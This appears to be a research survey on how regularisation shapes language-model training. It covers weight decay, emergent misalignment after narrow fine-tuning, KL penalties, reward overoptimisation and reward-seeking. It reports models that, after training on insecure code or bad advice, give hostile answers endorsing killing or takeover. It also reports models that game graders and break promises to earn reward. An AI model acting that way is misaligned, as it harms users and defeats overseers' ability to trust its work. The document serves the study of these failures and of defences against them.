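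This is good evidence that much of the damage comes from fitting exact token sequences. A drawback of random splitting is that it produced up to 5% more tokens and up to twice as much padded input. The models used no weight decay, so the experiment does not show whether random splitting would still help alongside strong decay.

### What strong decay changes

The textbook explanation is that smaller weights leave a model less capacity to store accidental details. Lovelace and colleagues note that this fits the higher loss on fresh text under strong weight decay. But weight decay also shortens the averaging window, and it did so drastically in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

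One epoch there took about 800 steps. At each run's highest learning rate, the window of 1/(sλ) steps was between a quarter and half of an epoch for all four tuned models, although their decays differed fourfold. For the best 300-million-parameter run with ordinary decay, the window was 10,000 steps, longer than the whole run. Until the learning rate fell, ordinary decay left about 92% of a passage's direct contribution by the time the passage appeared again, while strong decay left only 2%.

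Strong decay may therefore work by preventing the contributions of successive passes from adding up. If so, a shorter window and less memorisation describe the same process. However, the single-pass rule from Bergsma and colleagues does not predict how much decay is needed. For the strongly decayed 300-million-parameter run, it gives about 0.09, but 1.6 worked best.

The benefit of strong weight decay may also come from larger relative steps. By the equilibrium formula from Kosson and colleagues, the weights would rotate about seven times as far per step in the strongly decayed run as in the run with ordinary decay. A run without decay but with matching relative steps, like the one D'Angelo and colleagues used in single-pass training, would show how much of the benefit comes from step size.

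Researchers could test the role of the norm by multiplying the learning rate by four and dividing the weight decay by four. In theory, this keeps the window and the turning rate the same but makes the weights settle at four times the size. If the validation loss stayed the same, a small norm would not be the cause. Averaging saved copies of the weights would lengthen the window without changing the training steps.

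Researchers could measure memorisation separately by giving models the opening words of training passages and counting how often the models continue the passages word for word. They could then compare models that have different weight decays but equal validation loss. The gap between the loss on seen and unseen text is a less reliable measure of memorisation. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block several times in a row, the gap in a 511-million-parameter model shrank from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte, while the loss on unseen text rose.

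These experiments leave open whether strong weight decay reduces word-for-word memorisation. Chai and Xiong measured loss on unseen text, not whether models could reproduce their training text, and the lower validation loss in the decay studies does not answer the question either. Bordt and colleagues found faster forgetting under stronger decay, but this does not settle the question because their model was by then training on new text, whereas multi-epoch training repeats the same passages.

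## Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a small, narrow dataset can change its behaviour on subjects absent from the data. Betley and colleagues reported an example in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on programming requests paired with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model learned to write such code. It also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, some in favour of killing people or taking over the world, while a copy trained on secure code did not.

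The best-known test for the effect asks eight open questions, such as what the model would wish for, and a second language model scores the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues picked these eight because the answers were interesting. On these questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers.

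### Misbehaving in one domain or everywhere

A model can fit the insecure code by misbehaving only when it writes code, or by misbehaving everywhere. The training data contain only code, so both solutions fit them equally well. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports Soligo and colleagues' explanation that models learn the broad solution because it needs smaller weight changes than the narrow one and is more stable.

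This resembles the efficiency theory of modular addition, but weight decay can hardly be the cause here. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, fine-tuning took about 340 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01. At these settings, decay shrinks the weights by less than 0.04% in total. If training tends to produce small changes, that tendency must come mainly from gradient descent itself, which starts from the unchanged weights.

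A simple model shows how that could work. Suppose a network's tendency to answer harmfully is 3u + v on prompts from the trained domain and 3u on all others. The weight u acts on a feature that all prompts share, and v acts on a feature specific to the domain. Both weights start at zero, and training must raise the tendency in the domain to 1.

| Solution | u | v | Tendency in the domain | Tendency elsewhere | Squared norm |
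|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reached by gradient descent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Gradient descent moves u three times as fast as v because the output is three times as sensitive to u. It therefore ends at the solution with the smallest norm, which is mostly broad. Stopping halfway gives a tendency of 0.5 in the domain and 0.45 elsewhere. An L2 penalty likewise scales the solution down without making it narrower. Reaching the narrow solution requires training examples from outside the domain with a target of 0, which force u to 0 and v to 1.

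Real networks are not this simple, and their parts can learn at different speeds. But there is some evidence that the changes fine-tuning makes on different prompts share a large component. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed the internal activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They then reconstructed the changes on test prompts using only the 128 main directions of change on the training prompts. At the last token of each prompt, the reconstructed changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real ones. Test prompts whose activations resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also tended to change more similarly.

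### How common the effect is

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. To distinguish this from emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 sentence openings three times each, and a judge model scored every completion from 0 to 10, with 10 being fully aligned. They counted emergent misalignment as present if the insecure copy scored lower than the secure copy by a statistically significant margin. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

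Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, using two random seeds for all but one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect on both seeds, and three others showed it on one. Across these models and GPT-4o, the effect grew with model size (correlation 0.67), though they acknowledge that the few largest models could account for this correlation.

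*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by contrast, reports the effect across three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. It used new datasets, and insecure code seems to be a weak trigger. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained their 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all of them became misaligned.

Comparing against a secure copy is also a stricter test of whether the security flaws cause misalignment. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kaczér and colleagues found that 0.08% of answers to general questions were misaligned before fine-tuning, 1.3% after training on secure code and 4.0% after training on insecure code. Without the secure copy, researchers would attribute the whole increase to the security flaws. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the highest-rated answers from an online chemistry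 forum, though the lowest-rated answers caused more.

Scoring adds further uncertainty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured effect varies substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. The usual measure also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training, which lasted about 40 steps. For each run that ended with the effect, they looked for the latest copy that did not differ significantly from its secure counterpart. They measured task skill as the share of the total fall in code security that had already taken place:

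skill = (initial security − current security) / (initial security − final security)

| Model | Seed | Final difference from secure copy | Last safe step | Skill at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
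| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

At the last safe step, the models had acquired 93% of the skill on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. The best stopping point varied considerably, even between two runs of the same model, so a fixed number of steps would not work as a general rule.

"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished its other run 1.34 points below its secure copy, but this did not count as misalignment because the scores varied so much. Smaller differences of 1.02 and 1.21 did count for Qwen3-235B. The secure copies also gave misaligned answers, including 22% of the answers from DeepSeek-V3.1's secure copy in a separate test. The study used two seeds and one short pass over the data, so it shows only roughly when misalignment begins.

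GPT-4o's developer does not provide copies of the model from partway through fine-tuning, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of the task skill, and its difference from the secure copy fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. Smaller steps had much the same effect as fewer steps, as in the simple regression described earlier.

Reckless medical advice was much harder to separate from broad misbehaviour than code was. For 11 of the 12 models, the last safe copy came within the first four steps, after an average of 39% of the total fall in training loss, and the remaining model had no safe copy. None of the models reached 90% of the fall in loss before becoming misaligned. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast with code, because the progress measures differ and a model could learn most of a skill before its loss stops falling. The test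 also includes questions about harm and human safety, which overlap with reckless medical advice, so it may have detected some of the trained behaviour itself.

A separate test of truthfulness showed a different pattern. On code, 13 runs became less truthful, and early stopping prevented this in 11 of them while keeping an average of 99% of the skill. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost from the start, and one of these, a DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, had learned only 6% of the task by its last safe step. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that some models first learn a general tendency to deceive, with insecure coding as a special case, while others learn the task first and generalise later. Early stopping can help only the models that learn the task first.

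### Penalties for leaving the original model

Kaczér and colleagues tested defences a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They used four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering insecure code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice, with 5,400 training examples from each. They measured broad misbehaviour as the share of misaligned answers to the eight usual questions, each asked in three formats, and narrow misbehaviour as the share on 30 unseen questions from the training domain. An answer counted as misaligned if the judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

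One defence was the KL penalty, also common in reinforcement learning, with the original model θ₀ as its reference:

L = cross-entropy(θ) + β · KL(θ, θ₀)

The researchers computed the divergence on the fine-tuning examples themselves. The cross-entropy therefore rewards the model for giving the harmful answer, while the penalty discourages that answer on the same prompt. Suppose there are two possible answers and β is 1. If the original model gives the harmful one a probability of 10%, the total loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives it 48%. If the original probability is 1%, the loss is lowest at 28%, and if it is 0.01%, at 14%. The penalty thus makes it hardest to teach the answers that the original model was least likely to give.

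The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one run per setting.

| β | Code: broad | Code: narrow | Medical: broad | Medical: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.5% | 0% | 6.6% |

For their main comparison, Kaczér and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which cut broad misbehaviour by about 90% or more on all four datasets. But it also halved narrow misbehaviour on code and cut it by about 60% on legal and security advice. They count this as a drawback because a defence that blocks narrow behaviour may also block legitimate tasks. As with early stopping, narrow and broad misbehaviour were easier to separate on code. A weaker penalty of 0.03 worked well there, keeping nearly all of the narrow misbehaviour,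 but on medical advice it only halved the broad kind.

The KL penalty also kept the model from learning a harmless task, arithmetic in which the operators had exchanged meanings, so that "+" might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0–1%, the same as before training. The model could still learn to answer questions in Faroese with the penalty, scoring 44.6%, compared with 41.6% without it. This difference between the tasks may arise because the original model was confident of the usual answer in arithmetic but less certain in Faroese.

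The value of β is hard to interpret on its own. In the two-answer example, a β of 0.1 would let the model raise a harmful answer from 1% to 99.6%, so the penalty should hardly have blocked anything. The code may sum the divergence over many tokens but average the cross-entropy, which would make the effective β much larger than 0.1.

The researchers also tried a penalty on internal features, known as LDIFS:

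L = cross-entropy(θ) + γ · ‖x(θ) − x(θ₀)‖²

Here x contains the activations at every fifth layer for all tokens. This penalty had almost no effect on broad misbehaviour at any γ from 0.01 to 1. It also left narrow misbehaviour unchanged and did not hinder the altered arithmetic. It was therefore probably too weak to restrict the model at all, so the experiment gives little reason to rule out feature penalties in general.

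### Adding examples of good behaviour

A penalty leaves both the narrow and the broad solution available but changes the total loss of each. Adding ordinary, helpful answers to the training data makes the broad solution fit the data worse, because a model that misbehaves everywhere will get those examples wrong.

Kaczér and colleagues mixed in benign examples equal to 5% of the harmful data. They either drew these at random or selected those that misaligned models found hardest to predict. For each candidate answer, they computed A, the average loss per token of the original model, and M, the same quantity averaged over several misaligned models. They ranked the candidates by

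(M − A) / (A + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops answers with a very low A from dominating. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test. The researchers also removed refusals, which ranked highly but made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

They compared this with two methods that encourage bad behaviour during training, so that the weights need to change less to produce it. A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activations when it follows instructions to be evil and when it follows instructions to be helpful. Adding this vector to the activations during training supplies the "evil" shift from outside. Inoculation prompting does something similar by telling the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant. After training, the model runs without the vector or the prompt. Each cell in the table gives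 broad misbehaviour first and narrow misbehaviour second.

| Defence, 7-billion-parameter model | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| Random benign examples | 0.6% / 51.7% | 2.3% / 21.2% | 4.4% / 52.0% | 1.4% / 17.2% |
| Selected benign examples | 0.3% / 52.8% | 0.8% / 21.7% | 1.5% / 52.4% | 1.3% / 18.2% |
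| Persona vector | 0.1% / 51.3% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 0.2% / 29.7% | 1.8% / 6.2% |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9% / 53.2% | 16.5% / 18.1% | 9.8% / 52.5% | 17.9% / 14.7% |

Narrow misbehaviour looks low on legal and security advice partly because the judge rejected many of those answers as incoherent.

Selected examples gave the best overall result, reducing broad misbehaviour by an average of 94% without weakening the narrow kind. Persona vectors reduced broad misbehaviour by 97%, but they also removed much of the bad advice in the three advice domains. The model could still write insecure code. This suggests that the model produced bad advice largely through the same internal direction as its broad misbehaviour, while its skill at writing insecure code was more separate. That would also explain why early stopping and the KL penalty worked better on code.

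The advantage of careful selection was less clear in a 32-billion-parameter model. With 5% added data, broad misbehaviour on the three advice datasets was 4–8% with selected examples and 3–11% with random ones, down from 35–41% without a defence. Random prompts answered by the original model did about as well and led to fewer incoherent answers. Selection helped more consistently with 50% added data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in self-reports worked better on GPT-4.1 than mixing in benign data.

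### Misbehaviour that depends on context

A model that passes the usual test may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports such misbehaviour after three common defences: diluting the harmful data with benign examples, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

*ContextLift* (2026) found that mixing in general safety data reduced misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%. When the context included one sentence hinting at the training domain, misalignment rose again, to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal advice and 58.2% for medical advice. Repeating the same safety examples did not help.

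This is roughly what the two-weight model predicts. Benign examples from outside the domain push u towards zero, so the harmful tendency comes to depend on v. A sentence about medicine can then activate v even if the user has not asked for medical advice. The added data make the solution narrower, but it still covers more than the task itself.

*ContextLift* used benign examples set in contexts closer to the harmful data. The model then stopped giving bad advice when the context merely resembled its training data. On questions from the training domain, 93–99% of its answers were still misaligned, almost the same as with general safety data. Benign examples close to the harmful data can therefore teach a model to confine its bad advice more narrowly to the training domain.

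The length of prompts and answers can also distort these results. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why studies disagree about whether adding benign data helps, and attributes much of the disagreement to the short questions usually used for testing. Lengthening the questions substantially changed the measured misalignment in Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. No single property of the benign data explained the disagreement, but a region of the model's activations predicted which data would work. Rewriting benign examples to fall within that region made them more effective.

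Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar problem with the length of training answers. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The original misalignment was still there, so answer length explains only why it seemed so easy to reverse.

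### Less training or a different solution

If regularisation can select a different solution, some training runs should fit the harmful data equally well but behave better elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues looked for such runs by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest such advantage.

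| Test questions | Number | Largest advantage, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The usual questions | 24 | 16.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 |
| | 200 | 4.1 |
| Questions about harm | 24 | 14.4 |
| | 320 | 1.5 |

The advantage nearly vanished with enough questions, so the large values were probably noise. On the usual questions, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.83, so runs that fitted the bad advice better tended to behave worse elsewhere. This suggests that schedules affect misalignment mainly through how much the model learns. But Zhang and colleagues note that all the runs may have reached the same minimum. They also used only one model and one dataset for this test, and did not compare optimisers, penalties or weight decay strengths.

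The results on early stopping are harder to interpret. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had acquired 93% of its coding skill by step 8, while its alignment had barely changed. Its alignment fell sharply only after that. This could mean that a broad solution replaced a narrow one, as in grokking. But the skill measure could also have reached its ceiling while a single harmful tendency kept growing until it was strong enough to affect other answers.

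Schreiber and Goldstein tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving early-stopped models hostile prompts. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers under a prompt calling it evil, closer to its secure copy (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43–48% misaligned answers under three hostile prompts, close to the fully trained model (52–53%) and far above the secure copy (21–27%). So early stopping may have prevented the broad tendency from forming in DeepSeek, but in Qwen it seems only to have kept the tendency too weak to show up in the ordinary test.

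The KL penalty could also work in either way. It reduced broad misbehaviour more than narrow misbehaviour, which might mean that the model learned a different solution. But both figures measure how many answers cross a threshold. If a harmful tendency is weaker outside the trained domain, a modest overall reduction could bring most answers outside the domain below the threshold while leaving many answers within it above. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads again after a little training without the penalty. So if the penalty does produce a narrow solution, further training without it does not preserve that solution.

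To settle whether a penalty acts like less training, researchers could record narrow and broad misbehaviour throughout an unregularised run, then compare that path with the end points of runs under penalties of different strengths. End points on the path would mean that it does. Runs with added benign data would probably end well off the path. On medical advice, adding benign data removed more than 90% of broad misbehaviour without reducing narrow misbehaviour, whereas early stopping avoided misalignment only by losing most of the fall in training loss.

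## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model

In supervised fine-tuning, a KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the starting model to fit a fixed set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own to a prompt, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code. For qualities that no program can check, developers often use a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer.

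A grader measures only part of what developers want, so training can raise the score without improving the answers. A model might pass weak tests with code that doesn't work, or write longer answers because the reward model overrates length. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an early case in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Answers that exploit a grader are often rare in the starting model's output, which is one reason to penalise distance from that model.

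### The best policy under the penalty

Let q(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. With a KL penalty of strength b, training maximises

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) )

The best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/b) and rescales:

p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = b log(p*(y)/q(y)) + b log Z. Substituting this for the reward cancels q and leaves

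J(p) = b log Z − b Σ p(y) log( p(y)/p*(y) )

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the divergence of p from p*, which is zero only when p = p*, so p* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose two answers have starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1:

| Penalty strength b | Factor exp(1/b) | Probability of the second answer | Divergence from the start |
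|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of their starting probabilities at any penalty strength b, so the one that was more likely at the start stays more likely. The penalty also keeps rare exploits unlikely, but only if it is strong enough. Suppose an honest answer has a starting probability of 10% and a reward of 1, while an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 2. At b = 0.25, the honest answer is still about 1,800 times as likely as the exploit. Once b falls below 0.087, the exploit becomes more likely.

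### Reading the reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/b) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and p* is the updated belief. At b = 0.25, one extra point of reward is evidence favouring an answer 55 to 1. As b approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers, however unlikely they were at the start. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

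The Bayesian reading describes the optimum, which training may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches this optimum only as it converges. The model also learns only from answers it writes during training. At b = 0.05, the formula makes the exploit about 4,900 times as likely as the honest answer, but a model that writes the exploit once in a million attempts may never discover it. Even an exact Bayesian update gives the wrong result if the reward is wrong.

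### When more reward makes answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far they could optimise a language model for an imperfect reward before its answers got worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. This model labelled the training data for a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised language models against the proxy and recorded how the gold-standard model scored the answers.

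The gold score first rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the start, the score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and all the gains have gone by d = e^(α/β), which is 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 55 and return to its starting level at 403.

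Gao and colleagues also compared the KL penalty with early stopping. At the same distance from the start, the penalty produced more proxy reward but no more gold reward, so it offered no advantage over stopping at the right distance. The derivation suggests why. For a given distance, p* has the highest possible proxy reward, but the formula counts reward that an answer gets through the proxy's mistakes the same as reward it deserves. However, even the runs without the penalty were regularised. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes, PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, already limits how far each step can change the model's outputs.

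The same rise and fall occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results do not establish that the relationship includes a logarithm.

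That study also found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as answer length, so a tighter limit can change what a model learns as well as how much it learns. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear pattern in its effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from that gap.

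### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning favours solutions near the starting model even without a penalty for distance. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward recorded only success or failure, with no KL penalty. For each task they trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, then tested them on unrelated abilities. Among models with similar skill on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics.

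To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a small network that labelled handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, which meant that many different solutions scored 100%. They measured how much the network forgot about recognising clothes.

| Change during fine-tuning | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, start to final model | 96% |
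| KL divergence, final model to start | 93% |
| Activations | 52–55% |
| Weights, by three measures | 34–58% |

Divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly, which is evidence against explaining it by parameter norm alone.

Interventions support the account. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched that model's results. The outcome depended on which answers the network learned to give, not on the training algorithm.

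Lai and colleagues offered a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the science questions with four methods. The two that trained the model on its own answers caused less forgetting than the two that used answers from elsewhere, whether or not they included wrong answers. This is good evidence against the rival explanation, but it comes from one task.

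They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, training reaches the policy closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. This policy is the limit of p* as b approaches zero. It gives only right answers, with their starting probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If a model starts with 60% on a wrong answer, 30% on right answer A and 10% on right answer B, it should end with 75% on A and 25% on B, a divergence of 0.92 from the starting model.

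Ordinary gradient steps need not stop there. If a model can adjust each answer's logit separately, the log-odds of A over B grow at a rate proportional to

(p(A) − p(B)) · p(wrong)

The gradient steps keep raising the probability of A, the likelier right answer, until the model gives only A, at a divergence of 1.20 from the starting model. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* discusses such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Supervised training on examples of B would end further away, at 2.30, but supervised training on examples of A would end at the same place as the gradient steps. The preference for nearby solutions is therefore real in this simple case, but weaker than the theorem implies.

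Reinforcement learning can also do more than reweight what a model already does. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), it first matches problems to reasoning patterns from earlier training, which brings rapid gains, and can then improve the patterns themselves. In models that had learned a mixture of patterns, the patterns improved only when the training problems were harder. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why divergence on a new task disrupts old skills, or whether it does so in the largest models.

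### Models that follow their grader

A model can earn reward by doing what its developers intended or by working out what the grader will reward. The second strategy, called reward-seeking, differs from reward hacking, which means getting reward through unintended actions. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of reward-seeking without hacking, in which a model decides not to cheat on a test only because a grader would probably notice. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both strategies produce the same answers, so they can't be told apart by the reward they earn.

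Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership valued finishing the task. They then gave the models a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise.

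| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' choices of code style also followed the grader more as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Their response to conflicts between other authorities changed little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

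The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

An early checkpoint is the model that training would have produced if it had stopped there, so ending the o3 run sooner would have left a model less sensitive to its grader, though probably also less capable. A KL penalty might help when a model writes out its reasoning about the grader, because those words are part of its output and were presumably rarer in the starting model's output. It would do little about reasoning that never appears in the text. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of internal activations that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned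 grading.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

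A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains equally on K environments. In each, it can succeed with a local skill that works only there, or with a general strategy that works everywhere. The general strategy receives updates from all K environments and each local skill from only one. If every update strengthens a strategy in proportion to how often the model uses it, the general strategy wins when

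K > (starting probability of a local skill) / (starting probability of the general strategy)

Reward-seeking that starts out 100 times rarer than the local skills would then need more than 100 environments. *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in its own toy model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

A strategy that works across environments can still be harmless. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also transfers widely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could favour several motivations, including reward-seeking, and that none is certain to arise. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, varied data steered a network away from a shortcut towards a general rule. Varied data could favour reward-seeking in the same way, because predicting the grader is also a general rule.

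The formula for p* contains no such effect. If reward-seeking and a local skill earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum equals their starting ratio, however varied the training is. The prediction is therefore about how networks share what they learn between tasks before they reach the optimum. A strong KL penalty might keep a rare strategy rare, but it might also slow the learning of the local skills that compete with it.

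Neither 2026 result settles this, because Højmark and colleagues followed a single training run, and van der Weij and colleagues made a prediction about the variety of tasks, not the strength of a penalty. A direct test would repeat one run with several penalty strengths and several levels of task variety, stop each run at the same reward, and compare the models using the contrasting documents.
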